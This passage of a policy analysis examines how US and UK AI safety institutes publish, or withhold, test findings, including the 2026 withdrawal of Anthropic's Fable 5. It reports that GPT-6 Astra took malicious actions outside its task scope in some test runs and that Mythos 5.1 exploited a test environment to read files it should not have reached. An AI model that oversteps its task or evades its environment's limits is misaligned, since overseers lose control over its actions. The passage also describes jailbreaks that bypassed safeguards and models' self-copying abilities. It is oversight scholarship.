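Government findings now often appear in system cards, the safety documents that come with new models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a survey of outside assessment up to December 2025, found that the cards "vary substantially in how they describe third-party involvement" and often leave out the methods.

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations in 75 public cards and found that developers did 68% of them internally. Outsiders of all kinds account for the other 165 or so, and some of them receive money from the developers they help to evaluate. Outsiders often can't repeat the internal tests. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, concluded that this was true of several of the strongest results in Anthropic's card. A government result is therefore one of the few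 outside checks in a card, so it matters a good deal who words it.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), released with the model on 3 September, is the best example so far. It has a section on UK AISI's tests of whether Astra stays within the limits of its task. The institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra took malicious actions within the simulation, such as attacking open-source software unrelated to the exercise. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500.

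The section also includes the institute's reservations. Astra often suspected that it was in a simulation, and UK AISI could not yet tell how much this affected what the model did but was running further experiments to find out. In a separate test, the institute found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research.

OpenAI published this critical government finding, with counts, in its own card, which is a clear improvement on the September 2025 posts. It introduced the finding as "UK AISI's key findings", and the careful hedging suggests that the institute wrote the text or at least approved it, though the card does not state who wrote or approved it.

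OpenAI still decided where to put UK AISI's result, which appears far down the card and is not mentioned in the overview at the front. In that overview, OpenAI wrote that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor and better at "staying within its authorized scope". Both OpenAI's claim and UK AISI's result can be true, because OpenAI was comparing Astra with an older model and UK AISI was not. But many readers will read only the overview and come away believing that Astra did well at staying within its scope.

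CAISI is much less visible in the card, where the sections on hacking ability and jailbreaks contain results from private testers but none from CAISI. The little that the public knows about the American tests of Astra comes from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a sceptical commentary, reports that he confirmed the company went through a standard testing process with the government, which did not ask for any changes. His remark is consistent with CAISI finding nothing serious, but also with it finding problems and deciding that OpenAI should deal with them.

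Anthropic has gone further and characterised CAISI's opinion. On 30 June 2026, when the government let it bring back the two models it had withdrawn, the company published *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". CAISI has published no report on these tests, so readers cannot check how many attacks it tried, how many succeeded, or whether its researchers would have chosen those words. The post's one relevant figure is that a new filter blocks, in over 99% of cases, the bypass that had alarmed the government. Anthropic measured this itself, and the figure covers only one technique.

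Anthropic also badly needed government praise at the time. Customers had lost access to its newest models for more than two weeks because officials were worried about those same safeguards. This doesn't make the statement false, and misquoting an agency that had just helped settle the company's dispute would be risky. But readers can't tell whether the statement fairly summarizes CAISI's results or is just the most flattering sentence from a long, mixed report.

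In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic disclosed that an outside "partner" had seen Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in its test environment to read files it should not have been able to reach. Anthropic rated the incident low severity and said it disclosed the incident for transparency. It deserves some credit for including the incident, which it could have left out. But it did not name the partner in that passage, so readers can't tell whether a government was involved or whether the partner agreed with the rating.

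The institutes used to publish such findings themselves. In December 2024, for example, they published their results for o1, which OpenAI had left out of the model's system card.

### The case for repairing flaws in private

A tester has good reason to tell the developer first and stay quiet until the flaw is fixed, because publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. If CAISI had announced the two flaws in ChatGPT Agent on the day it confirmed them, every user of the product would have been exposed for the one business day OpenAI took to fix them. Keeping the report private for that day did the public no harm.

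Cooperation also helps testers find more. Both companies gave the institutes access that no outsider has, including to unprotected versions of their models and details of how the safeguards work. Anthropic wrote that deeper access led to more sophisticated discoveries, and that a long collaboration found problems a single test would have missed. If companies expected every weakness to appear in a government press release, they would probably share less, and the institutes would miss flaws that criminals might later find. On this view, an institute may protect the public better by publishing less.

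Success rates can also mislead. OpenAI pointed out that UK AISI had information that real attackers lack and did not have to worry about being banned. A headline figure from such a test would exaggerate the danger to the public, but the institute could address this by explaining the test conditions, as CAISI did in its GLM-5.2 report.

The argument depends heavily on developers fixing what testers report. The September 2025 posts are encouraging on this point but selective. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), by Stephen Casper and colleagues for the Belfer Center, provides a broader test. It covers 1,120 findings from 449 reports that governments, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. Of these, 211 were adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might point to a safety hazard, and 179 met the paper's criteria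 for significant risk. For 154 of the 179, or 86%, Casper and colleagues found no public record of a specific and proportionate response that the company had linked to the finding.

The Belfer Center study counted a response only if the company had documented it in public and attributed it to the finding, so the 86% of serious warnings without a recorded response may include flaws that developers fixed quietly. The study also starts from published findings, which leaves out any flaw that CAISI reports privately and the company never mentions. It does establish that the public usually can't verify the claim that developers fix the flaws they are told about, so anyone defending private repair has to ask the public to take those fixes on trust.

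The argument also applies only to flaws that a developer can patch, and a capability is not such a flaw. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that CAISI had been evaluating its models' abilities in hacking, chemistry and biology for more than a year. Pending repairs cannot explain why CAISI published none of those evaluations under its own name after 2024. There may be other reasons, especially in biology, where publishing a detailed account of a model's abilities might itself be dangerous. But hacking scores are evidently not too sensitive to publish, since CAISI has published them for American models whenever it needed a comparison for a Chinese one.

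### Publishing after the repair

The computer security industry long ago settled on a compromise between secrecy and openness called coordinated disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw tells the maker privately and gives it time to prepare a fix. The flaw then becomes public, so that users know to update and other engineers can learn from the mistake.

OpenAI follows this practice when it finds the flaws itself. While testing Astra, it discovered previously unknown weaknesses in a browser and an operating system. In the Astra card, it wrote that it had reported them to the maintainers and was withholding the product names to protect systems that "may remain unpatched". That justifies withholding the names only until a fix is released.

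The ChatGPT Agent case shows that the same approach works for AI products. On 12 September, about two months after CAISI's tests, OpenAI published the number of flaws, what an attacker could have done with them, the success rate and the repair time. If OpenAI could safely publish these facts then, so could CAISI. Security therefore explains why CAISI said nothing in July, but not why it has published no account of its own since.

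A better objection is that jailbreaks are not much like ordinary software bugs. In a footnote to *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic noted that software flaws are generally easier to find and patch. A developer can block one jailbreak and remain vulnerable to a slight variation of it, and a technique that no longer works on Claude may still work on a competitor's model. It can be unclear when a jailbreak has been fixed, so there may never be a safe date for publishing the method.

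But an institute can publish a useful result without revealing the method, as the two institutes did in their 2024 report on Claude. The same post by Anthropic points to a more systematic way to do this, a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks that the company is working on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft has four criteria: how much capability an attacker gains beyond existing tools, how many kinds of harmful task the technique works for, how little effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack, and how easily others could discover it. Anthropic compared the idea with the scoring system that security engineers use for software flaws.

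With such a scale, CAISI could publish a short notice on each serious finding, giving the product, a severity score, the date of the report and the date of the repair. These details wouldn't help an attacker much. Customers could see how quickly each developer responds, which they can't learn from the developers' own posts. The notices would also draw attention to flaws that stay open for months, which a company is least likely to announce.

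The present arrangement also gives the public an unrepresentative sample. OpenAI and Anthropic chose to write about their tests in September 2025, and Anthropic encouraged other developers to share their own lessons. A company with worse results or slower repairs can publish nothing, and neither institute has published figures that would reveal this. A reader who knows only the September posts therefore cannot tell whether a one-day repair is normal or the best case in more than 40 evaluations. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* lists greater transparency about capabilities and risks as a benefit of outside testing. That aim is worthwhile but hard to achieve when the company being tested decides what is published.

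The remaining worry is that a company that dislikes such notices might stop supplying early models. An agreement that set the terms of publication in advance would remove much of this risk, because the developer would know what to expect when it handed over a model. The announcements of 2024 and 2026 contain no sign of such a clause.

### Models that nobody can recall

Fixing flaws privately works for a closed model because every user uses the same copy. When OpenAI fixed ChatGPT Agent, it protected all its customers at once, including those who didn't know about the flaws.

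The developer of an open-weight model can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. Z.ai can release a better version of GLM-5.2, but the old one stays on users' machines and in the products they have built with it. Waiting for a repair before publishing makes much less sense for these models, because many users will never get the repair. The people running the model can still reduce the risk by adding their own filters or switching to another model, but they need to know about the weakness. So CAISI has a sound reason to publish safeguard findings on open-weight models sooner than on closed ones.

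The same fact makes publishing the details more dangerous. If an institute described a new way to hijack agents based on DeepSeek's R1-0528, attackers could use it against old copies for years. The institute should publish how often attacks succeed but withhold any new method. Publishing jailbreaks is less risky, because a criminal who has the weights doesn't need them.

Private repair can also work for an open-weight model during the short period before its weights are released. Z.ai used this period for GLM-5.3. The joint British and American report on Kimi K3 appeared four days before Moonshot planned to release the weights, which left the company very little time to act on it. American developers have used this period too. *Frontier AI Auditing* mentions that outsiders reviewed OpenAI's safety work for the release of gpt-oss.

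Open weights can therefore justify some of the difference in how CAISI treats American and Chinese models. It is reasonable to warn the public promptly about a DeepSeek model that people have already downloaded, and to give OpenAI a day, or even a few months, to repair ChatGPT. But the same reasoning supports a prompt warning about gpt-oss, because OpenAI cannot recall it, just as DeepSeek cannot recall R1. CAISI has published no safeguard report on gpt-oss.

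## The June 2026 order to stop publishing, and the forced withdrawal of two Anthropic models

By June 2026, CAISI had not published an assessment of an American model for almost a year and a half. That month, White House officials reportedly told it to pause its public reports on models. The same week, the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent department, forced Anthropic to take its two newest models offline. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) called this the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model.

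Both steps grew out of alarm over Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic released that model in April to selected organisations only, because it could find unknown flaws in widely used software and combine them into working attacks.

### Three heads in four months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, as CAISI's director, then dropped him within days. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that Burns was still completing the formalities of joining when the department picked Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Donald Trump's first term. A Commerce official thanked Burns and said only that the department had decided to go in another direction. Transformer wrote that the White House had Burns removed four days into the job, partly because of its dislike of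 Anthropic.

The administration's antipathy toward Anthropic was publicly known. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful purpose" without exemptions for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The administration then ordered federal agencies to stop using the models and labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic went to court. Even a friendlier government might have hesitated to put a former Anthropic employee in charge of testing the company's products, but no official gave that as the reason.

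Fall resigned on 20 July, three months after his appointment. The Commerce Department confirmed his departure without explaining it, Quartz (2026) reported, and made Arvind Raman, NIST's new director, acting head of CAISI. CAISI still had no permanent leader in November. This turnover probably makes critical reports on American models less likely, because someone has to defend such a report to the commerce secretary and the White House. A director whose predecessor lost the job within days is badly placed to do that, as is an acting director who also runs the rest of NIST.

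### Who leads the testing

While Commerce was changing directors, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) was working on its own plan for safety testing. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported on 4 May that ONCD had met technology companies and trade groups the week before and was discussing a framework in which the Pentagon would lead safety testing of models used by federal, state and local governments. This plan would have taken the lead away from CAISI.

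The next day Commerce announced CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Later in May the announcement disappeared from the department's website. Its address first returned an error message and then redirected visitors to CAISI's own site, according to a Reuters story carried by ARY News, *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*. The redirect suggests that someone took the page down deliberately, though neither Commerce nor the White House explained why.

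Most of the officials competing to act on CAISI's tests worked outside the agency. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was a rival of CAISI but was also invited to help run it. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) later reported that, at about the time of Burns's removal, Howard Lutnick had asked Cairncross to co-manage CAISI with Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported in June that Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved in AI, while the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and his allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency.

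### Executive Order 14409

An early draft of the order would have given the National Security Agency (NSA), the Treasury and other agencies 90 days to test new models. CyberScoop reported that Trump postponed it in May, hours before the planned announcement. On 2 June he signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which cut the period to 30 days.

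The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop classified tests of how well a model can hack, and set a threshold. The director of the NSA decides which models exceed it, and each one that does becomes a "covered frontier model". Its developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which the government helps to choose. Taking part is voluntary, and the order disclaims any authority to require licences for new models.

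The order doesn't name CAISI. It gives the commerce secretary, acting through NIST's director, a consulting role in designing the process. But it doesn't list either of them among the officials the NSA director consults about individual models.

The order also does not require agencies to inform the public. They may share assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate", and developers can demand nondisclosure when they hand over a model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that NIST's earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic had not provided for public transparency either. However, the classified process covers only hacking. The order does not make results on biology, hijacked agents or sabotage secret, and it does not forbid CAISI to publish its own unclassified tests.

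Some also doubted whether the chosen agencies could do the work. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, noted that CISA had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials under Trump.

### The instruction to pause

On 9 June the *Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the executive order. Cairncross was one of those officials, according to Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The officials were increasingly worried that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. CAISI would continue testing models and working with other agencies. Some people in the administration thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already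 doing.

A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, said only that "numerous agencies" contribute to the president's AI agenda. No official has published the instruction, so outsiders know its scope only from press reports. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* connected the instruction with reports that some officials wanted the traditional security agencies to lead on AI and national security. That fits the text of the executive order. But if Cairncross had already accepted Lutnick's invitation, the instruction also came partly from CAISI's own management.

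### The case for secrecy

The security argument was much stronger in June 2026 than it would have been two years earlier. In 2024 the institutes' hacking scores mostly measured how well a model did on competition exercises. By the spring of 2026 Mythos was finding unknown flaws in code that human experts had examined for decades. A careful government report on such a model could help a foreign intelligence service decide which model to steal, what to use it for and which safeguards to attack.

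Public reports could also undermine the classified tests. If CAISI published a series of detailed hacking scores and outsiders learned which models the NSA had designated, they could work out roughly where the secret threshold lay. A developer that wanted to avoid designation could then try to keep its model just below that threshold. Officials can't take back a report that reveals too much, so briefly delaying publication while agencies agree on the rules is a reasonable precaution.

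The government also uses these models. Mitchell noted in April that the NSA was reportedly using Mythos Preview, and on 5 June Trump directed the security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. If an intelligence agency relies on a model, a report on how to hijack that model also describes a weakness in the agency's tools.

These are good reasons to withhold attack methods, unrepaired flaws and the threshold itself, but much weaker reasons to withhold overall results, such as the Mythos Preview scores that CAISI itself printed in July. Secrecy about Mythos also can't explain why CAISI published no assessment of an American model in the 15 months before Mythos appeared. Even the Office of Senator Budd (2026), which accepted the security concerns, asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research where possible.

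### What stopped and what continued

CAISI published three assessments of Chinese models after 9 June, the last of them on 17 September, and NIST's list also includes guidance documents from those months. In a letter of 13 August, Khanna (2026) complained about what CAISI had left out of its latest evaluations of Chinese models. The Associated Press's statement in November that the center "has stopped publishing its research", in a story that ran as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), is therefore wrong if taken literally.

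The Associated Press may have been thinking mainly of American models. It added that in August Congress began asking why CAISI had suddenly stopped publishing reports on how safely "certain AI systems" were performing. But "suddenly" doesn't fit the American models either, because in June there was no series of reports on them for officials to stop.

The instruction therefore had little visible effect beyond a gap between 9 June and 17 July, when no model assessment appeared. Officials may have exempted Chinese models from the start or approved each report as an exception. The pause may also have lapsed once agencies finished the new testing framework in August, in which case CAISI has since been free to report on American models but hasn't.

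The instruction may have had a larger effect that outsiders cannot see, if CAISI was preparing a report on Mythos or another American model at the time. CAISI's silence on American models could have been its own choice before June, but for at least part of the time since then it has probably been following the instruction.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5 go offline

On 9 June, the day of the *Journal*'s story, Anthropic released one new model in two versions. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted organisations. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports, citing a source close to the company, that Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and had met no objection.

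Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon notified Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to contact Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, not just Anthropic's. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

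Accounts of 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spoken with Anthropic for hours early that day, trying to get the company to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both versions down, with no details of the threat.

Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. He required Anthropic to get government approval before making either version available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. American export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both versions for everyone.

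Ten days earlier, Trump had signed an order that disclaimed any licensing requirement for new models. Lutnick avoided this limit by using export law. He sent what officials call an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence. S&P Global (2026) reported that such letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy Departments. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground", because Lutnick relied on powers not designed for publicly available AI systems.

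### What the government said and what Anthropic answered

Lutnick's letter gave no specific details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). David Sacks, a presidential adviser and former AI czar, gave the fullest account of the administration's case in a post on X the next day. He wrote that a trusted partner had got past the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos. According to Sacks, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the administration acted "reluctantly".

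The press reported other reasons. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) relayed a report by the news site Semafor that the White House also suspected a China-linked group of gaining access to Mythos. Anthropic responded that officials had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak.

Herrera and Nolan, citing the *Washington Post*, described an earlier dispute over access to Mythos. The government had approved 111 organisations, and Anthropic had then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. The NSA was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If that is right, Amazon's discovery gave officials an opportunity to do something that some of them already wanted to do.

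Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow. It consisted mainly of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws, which people who defend software do every day. Anthropic later repeated the work with other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, and all eight models it tried could write the one attack demonstration that Fable 5 had produced. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and said the government's response was "way out of line" with the report's contents.

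Anthropic's account became slightly less reassuring over time. On 12 June the company wrote that it had seen the technique find a few minor, known flaws. On 30 June it added that in one case the model had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw.

The disagreement is about how much a narrow bypass proves. Anthropic sets its filters to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past them still can't reach the dangerous abilities. It argues that Amazon got only as far as this safety margin, and its comparison with weaker models supports this claim for the requests Amazon tried. But the comparison doesn't show how far someone could get by developing the technique further. The government was right to treat the bypass as a warning, but it has published no evidence that the technique reached anything dangerous.

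### Who tested and what the public can read

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the action was based on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call. When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he replied that another part of the department, CAISI, handles assessments.

Transformer described a much smaller role for CAISI. It found that CAISI seemed to have tested the model days before the withdrawal, and that Fall had reportedly briefed officials or received a briefing on the model's abilities. But it found that the tests had little influence on the decision, which came from a contest among people close to the president, including Sacks, Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Fall later held technical meetings with Anthropic and officials in Washington.

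Kessler's testimony is difficult to reconcile with Anthropic's report that CAISI had a high opinion of Fable 5's safeguards. If both accounts are accurate, the department cited its own testers as the source of its risk assessments even though those testers thought highly of the safeguards. CAISI may have considered the underlying model dangerous and its safeguards good, and left others to decide whether the safeguards were sufficient. It may also have formed its opinion only after the withdrawal. A short public report could have resolved the discrepancy.

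| Who examined it | What they examined | Reported result | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Fable 5's safeguards after launch | A bypass that led the model to identify software flaws | Descriptions by Anthropic and the press |
| CAISI | Old and new safeguards | "Extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic | One sentence in Anthropic's post |
| Anthropic | The attack demonstration on eight other models | All eight could produce it | A summary in Anthropic's post |
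| Katie Moussouris | Amazon's report | The government overreacted | Her remarks to Axios |

The government has not published its own technical findings. Four days after the withdrawal, Amrith Ramkumar of the *Wall Street Journal* told PBS that few specifics were known, because "they haven't released much" about what Amazon had found. According to Transformer, Anthropic's system card for the two models lists several vulnerabilities discovered by UK AISI and none by CAISI.

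The government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls four days later. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Lutnick confirmed the change on X, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

Anthropic promised the government wider early access to models and their safeguards, rapid warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government tests. None of these commitments involves publishing what government testers find.

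### Severity without a report

The Fable case is strong evidence against assuming that CAISI's silence on American models reflects leniency toward American companies. The administration shut down Anthropic's most advanced products while the company, valued at $965 billion, was preparing to sell shares to the public. A critical report from CAISI would almost certainly have done less damage. Anthropic's customers lost access to the models without seeing any findings, while DeepSeek's users could read harsh findings about its models and keep using them.

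If CAISI already thought well of Fable 5's safeguards on 12 June, a published report saying so would have helped Anthropic a great deal the next morning. Withholding results can protect officials as well as developers, because outsiders then have no government findings to judge a decision against.

Leniency is even harder to measure because the government acted through a private letter. The public learned of Lutnick's letter within hours because Anthropic had to explain why its models had disappeared. A company that received a milder request might comply and never mention it. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, and other requests may have gone unreported.

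The case also weakens the argument that American silence comes from depending on companies for access to their models, at least after June 2026. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process. A government that can force a company to withdraw its main product has less reason to fear that the company will stop supplying test versions. CAISI's staff still rely on developers for daily technical help, so some of that fear may remain.

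The forced withdrawal affected only Anthropic, which was already in disputes with the administration. An official told Axios that the government did not consider other companies' models a national security threat, because they did not reach the standard set by Mythos. Sacks denied that the earlier disputes had played any part. Without published tests of Fable 5 and its competitors under the same conditions, outsiders can't tell whether the government applied a consistent standard or treated Anthropic more harshly than other companies.

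### A testing framework that stayed secret

The executive order gave agencies until 1 August to design the voluntary testing framework. On 5 August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the White House and AI companies were working on secret safety measures, while lawmakers criticised the administration's "ad-hoc" strategy. The White House finalised the framework that month, but CBS News (2026) reported that it had still not released the text by 10 September. In the autumn, ONCD declined to hand over key documents.

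Secrecy about the rules is harder to defend than secrecy about the tests. Publishing the hacking benchmarks or the exact threshold could help a developer evade them, but disclosing who may take part, how long a review lasts and whether a developer can challenge a decision would reveal nothing about how to attack a computer. Publishing the framework's text would also show whether it allows CAISI to publish any results.

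Mingyan (Iris) Liu made a related criticism in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The director of the NSA can both set the standard for covered models and decide which models meet it, and no outside expert can catch a mistake. Liu proposed bringing in research centres that the government already funds, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and take no money from the developers whose models they would assess. The security agencies would still make the final decision. Her proposal would not give the public the results, but classified tests could still be checked independently.

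The voluntary safety accord that Trump reached with leading AI companies in September did little to fill the gap. He asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", and as of early November the administration had not said how it would check that they kept their promises. Unless the government also publishes its own findings, the public will mostly depend on the companies to report their faults.

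### Closer to the White House

In the autumn of 2026, CAISI received its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. In the new name, "advancing innovation" comes before standards.

A change in who directs the staff may matter more than the name. On 12 October Reuters relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration made decisions about AI. CAISI is still officially part of Commerce, but in November two former government officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report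 informally to a White House office.

Critics fear that politics will influence technical judgements on matters such as cybersecurity and biological weapons, and that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the AI industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said she hoped for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts who would serve the public. The reports contain no example of anyone altering a finding. But an informal arrangement makes interference harder to detect, because it may leave no record of who asked for a change or held back a report.

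Supporters argue that being closer to the president could give CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. The Fable affair strengthens their case, because the government's specialist testers apparently had little influence on the government's most important decision about a model. Officials who work directly with Kratsios and Cairncross may be heard next time. But they would also work for Cairncross, who reportedly helped to stop CAISI's public reports in June, and would probably need his agreement to publish a report on an American model.

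## The UK institute's anonymous and pooled results, 2024 and 2025

In its two broadest publications before 2026, UK AISI reported serious weaknesses in leading models without revealing whose models they were. In May 2024 it replaced the names of five models with colours, and in December 2025 it pooled results from two years of testing on more than 30 systems. It had no fixed rule against naming models, because between those publications it named Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in its joint reports with its American counterpart.

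### Five models under colour labels

On 20 May 2024, UK AISI published test results for five publicly available language models. It called them Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow, and said only that they came from "major labs". Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) pointed out that readers did not know the models' names or whether the institute had access to the latest versions.

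The institute had left out model names from the start. UK AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, published in February 2024, described asking an unnamed model for careers advice for imaginary teenagers. For a teenager who liked French and history, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time if the parents were affluent and 13% of the time if they were less affluent.

The May tests covered four areas. To test hacking, the institute used 83 public challenges for high-school students, 12 for university students and 10 private ones. The best models solved more than half of the school challenges but made almost no progress on the university ones. They did about as well on the private challenges as on the public ones, so they had probably not just memorised the answers.

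In chemistry and biology, the institute compared the models with human experts on more than 600 private questions. The experts could search the web and spend up to an hour on each question. For the agent tests, the institute set short tasks that a software engineer would finish within an hour and long ones that could take more than four hours. To test safeguards, it asked harmful questions directly and then repeated them with a simple attack.

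| Label | Chemistry and biology | Short agent tasks completed | Harmful questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purple | Similar to experts, better on some topics | 20–40% | Answered almost all within five attempts under attack |
| Blue | Similar to experts | 20–40% | Answered almost all within five attempts under attack |
| Red | Similar to experts | Not reported | Answered almost all within five attempts under attack |
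| Green | Slightly weaker than experts | Under 10% | Same under attack; answered up to 28% with no attack |
| Yellow | More incomplete answers than experts | Not reported | Not reported |

No model completed a long agent task. The institute said it had concentrated on the most capable models for some problems, which may be why the results for Red and Yellow have gaps. It contradicted itself about Green, listing it among the models it had tried on long tasks and later saying it had not tried Green on them.

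Each colour stood for the same model throughout, so readers could build a profile of each one. The Green model was poor at agent tasks and unusually likely to answer harmful questions, which its business customers would have wanted to know. But readers can't use the table to rank the models' resistance to attack, because the institute built a different attack for each model, and one might have looked weak because the testers had found a particularly good attack.

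The institute sent each developer detailed findings on its own model, while the public saw results identified only by colour. A developer could probably use its findings to work out which colour was its own and compare itself with four unnamed competitors.

### Pooled results from more than 30 systems

UK AISI published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* on 18 December 2025, covering language models released between 2022 and October 2025. In a summary, *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute acknowledged that it had until then shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies.

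The capability findings show rapid progress:

- The best models completed 50% of apprentice-level hacking tasks on average, up from less than 9% in late 2023. In 2025 a model completed an expert-level task for the first time.
- The length of hacking tasks that models could complete, measured by how long a human expert would need, doubled roughly every eight months.
- By mid-2025 the best models could do more than 40% of software tasks that take a person over an hour, compared with under 5% in late 2023.
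- Models scored up to 60% higher than experts with doctorates on open-ended science questions, and almost 90% higher on questions about fixing failed experiments.
- On simplified tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself onto other computers, the top success rate rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% by summer 2025.

The institute wrote that it did "not label specific models or companies". Most charts plot unnamed models' scores by release date, and many add a line tracking the best result so far. Some use letters instead. The five strongest models on the self-copying tests are Models A to E, two in the safeguards chapter are Models A and B, and the companies in another chart are Providers A to F. The institute did not indicate that a letter refers to the same model from one chart to the next, so readers can't build profiles of the models as they could with the colours.

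The report does name companies when it describes progress in safeguards, crediting OpenAI's safety training and Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, two of the measures that preceded the improvement. A company could therefore get public credit for a good defence without the report naming those with bad ones.

The institute promised regular editions, but by late November 2026 its list of posts included no second edition. It has updated some of the figures separately. In a May 2026 post, for example, UK AISI reported that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling faster than before.

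### How long the safeguards held

The least flattering result in the Trends Report is that the institute found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. With these jailbreaks, the systems gave answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. The institute also measured how long its experts took to find a jailbreak.

| Comparison | Weaker case | Stronger case |
|---|---|---|
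| Two leading systems released six months apart (biological misuse) | 10 minutes | More than 7 hours |
| Two recent models from different companies (biological misuse) | 30 minutes | More than ten times as long |
| One model, two kinds of request | 10 minutes (other misuse) | 5 hours (biological misuse) |
| Open-weight model and well-defended closed model | 20 minutes | 5 hours |

The result in the first row received the most attention. The faster attack used a publicly known weakness and made the first system comply with 98% of requests. The slower attack was new and complex, and succeeded 89% of the time. The institute estimated that the slower attack took about 40 times as much effort, and expected a novice to need far longer than its experts.

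In its press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the government described this as a 40-fold improvement "between model generations". The evidence does not establish this, because the institute compared two systems without disclosing whether the same company had made both. If different companies made them, much of the gap could come from one company taking more care than the other. The second row shows that two recent models can differ more than tenfold for that reason. If the institute had named the two systems, anyone could have checked the government's description.

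The institute concluded that such differences depend mostly on how much effort and money the developer puts into safeguards. It compared the models' scores on GPQA, a public science test, with how well they had resisted attacks in a public competition. Capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). If the institute is right, publicity could make a difference, because a company embarrassed by a 30-minute result could improve it by spending more.

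### Why the institute withheld names

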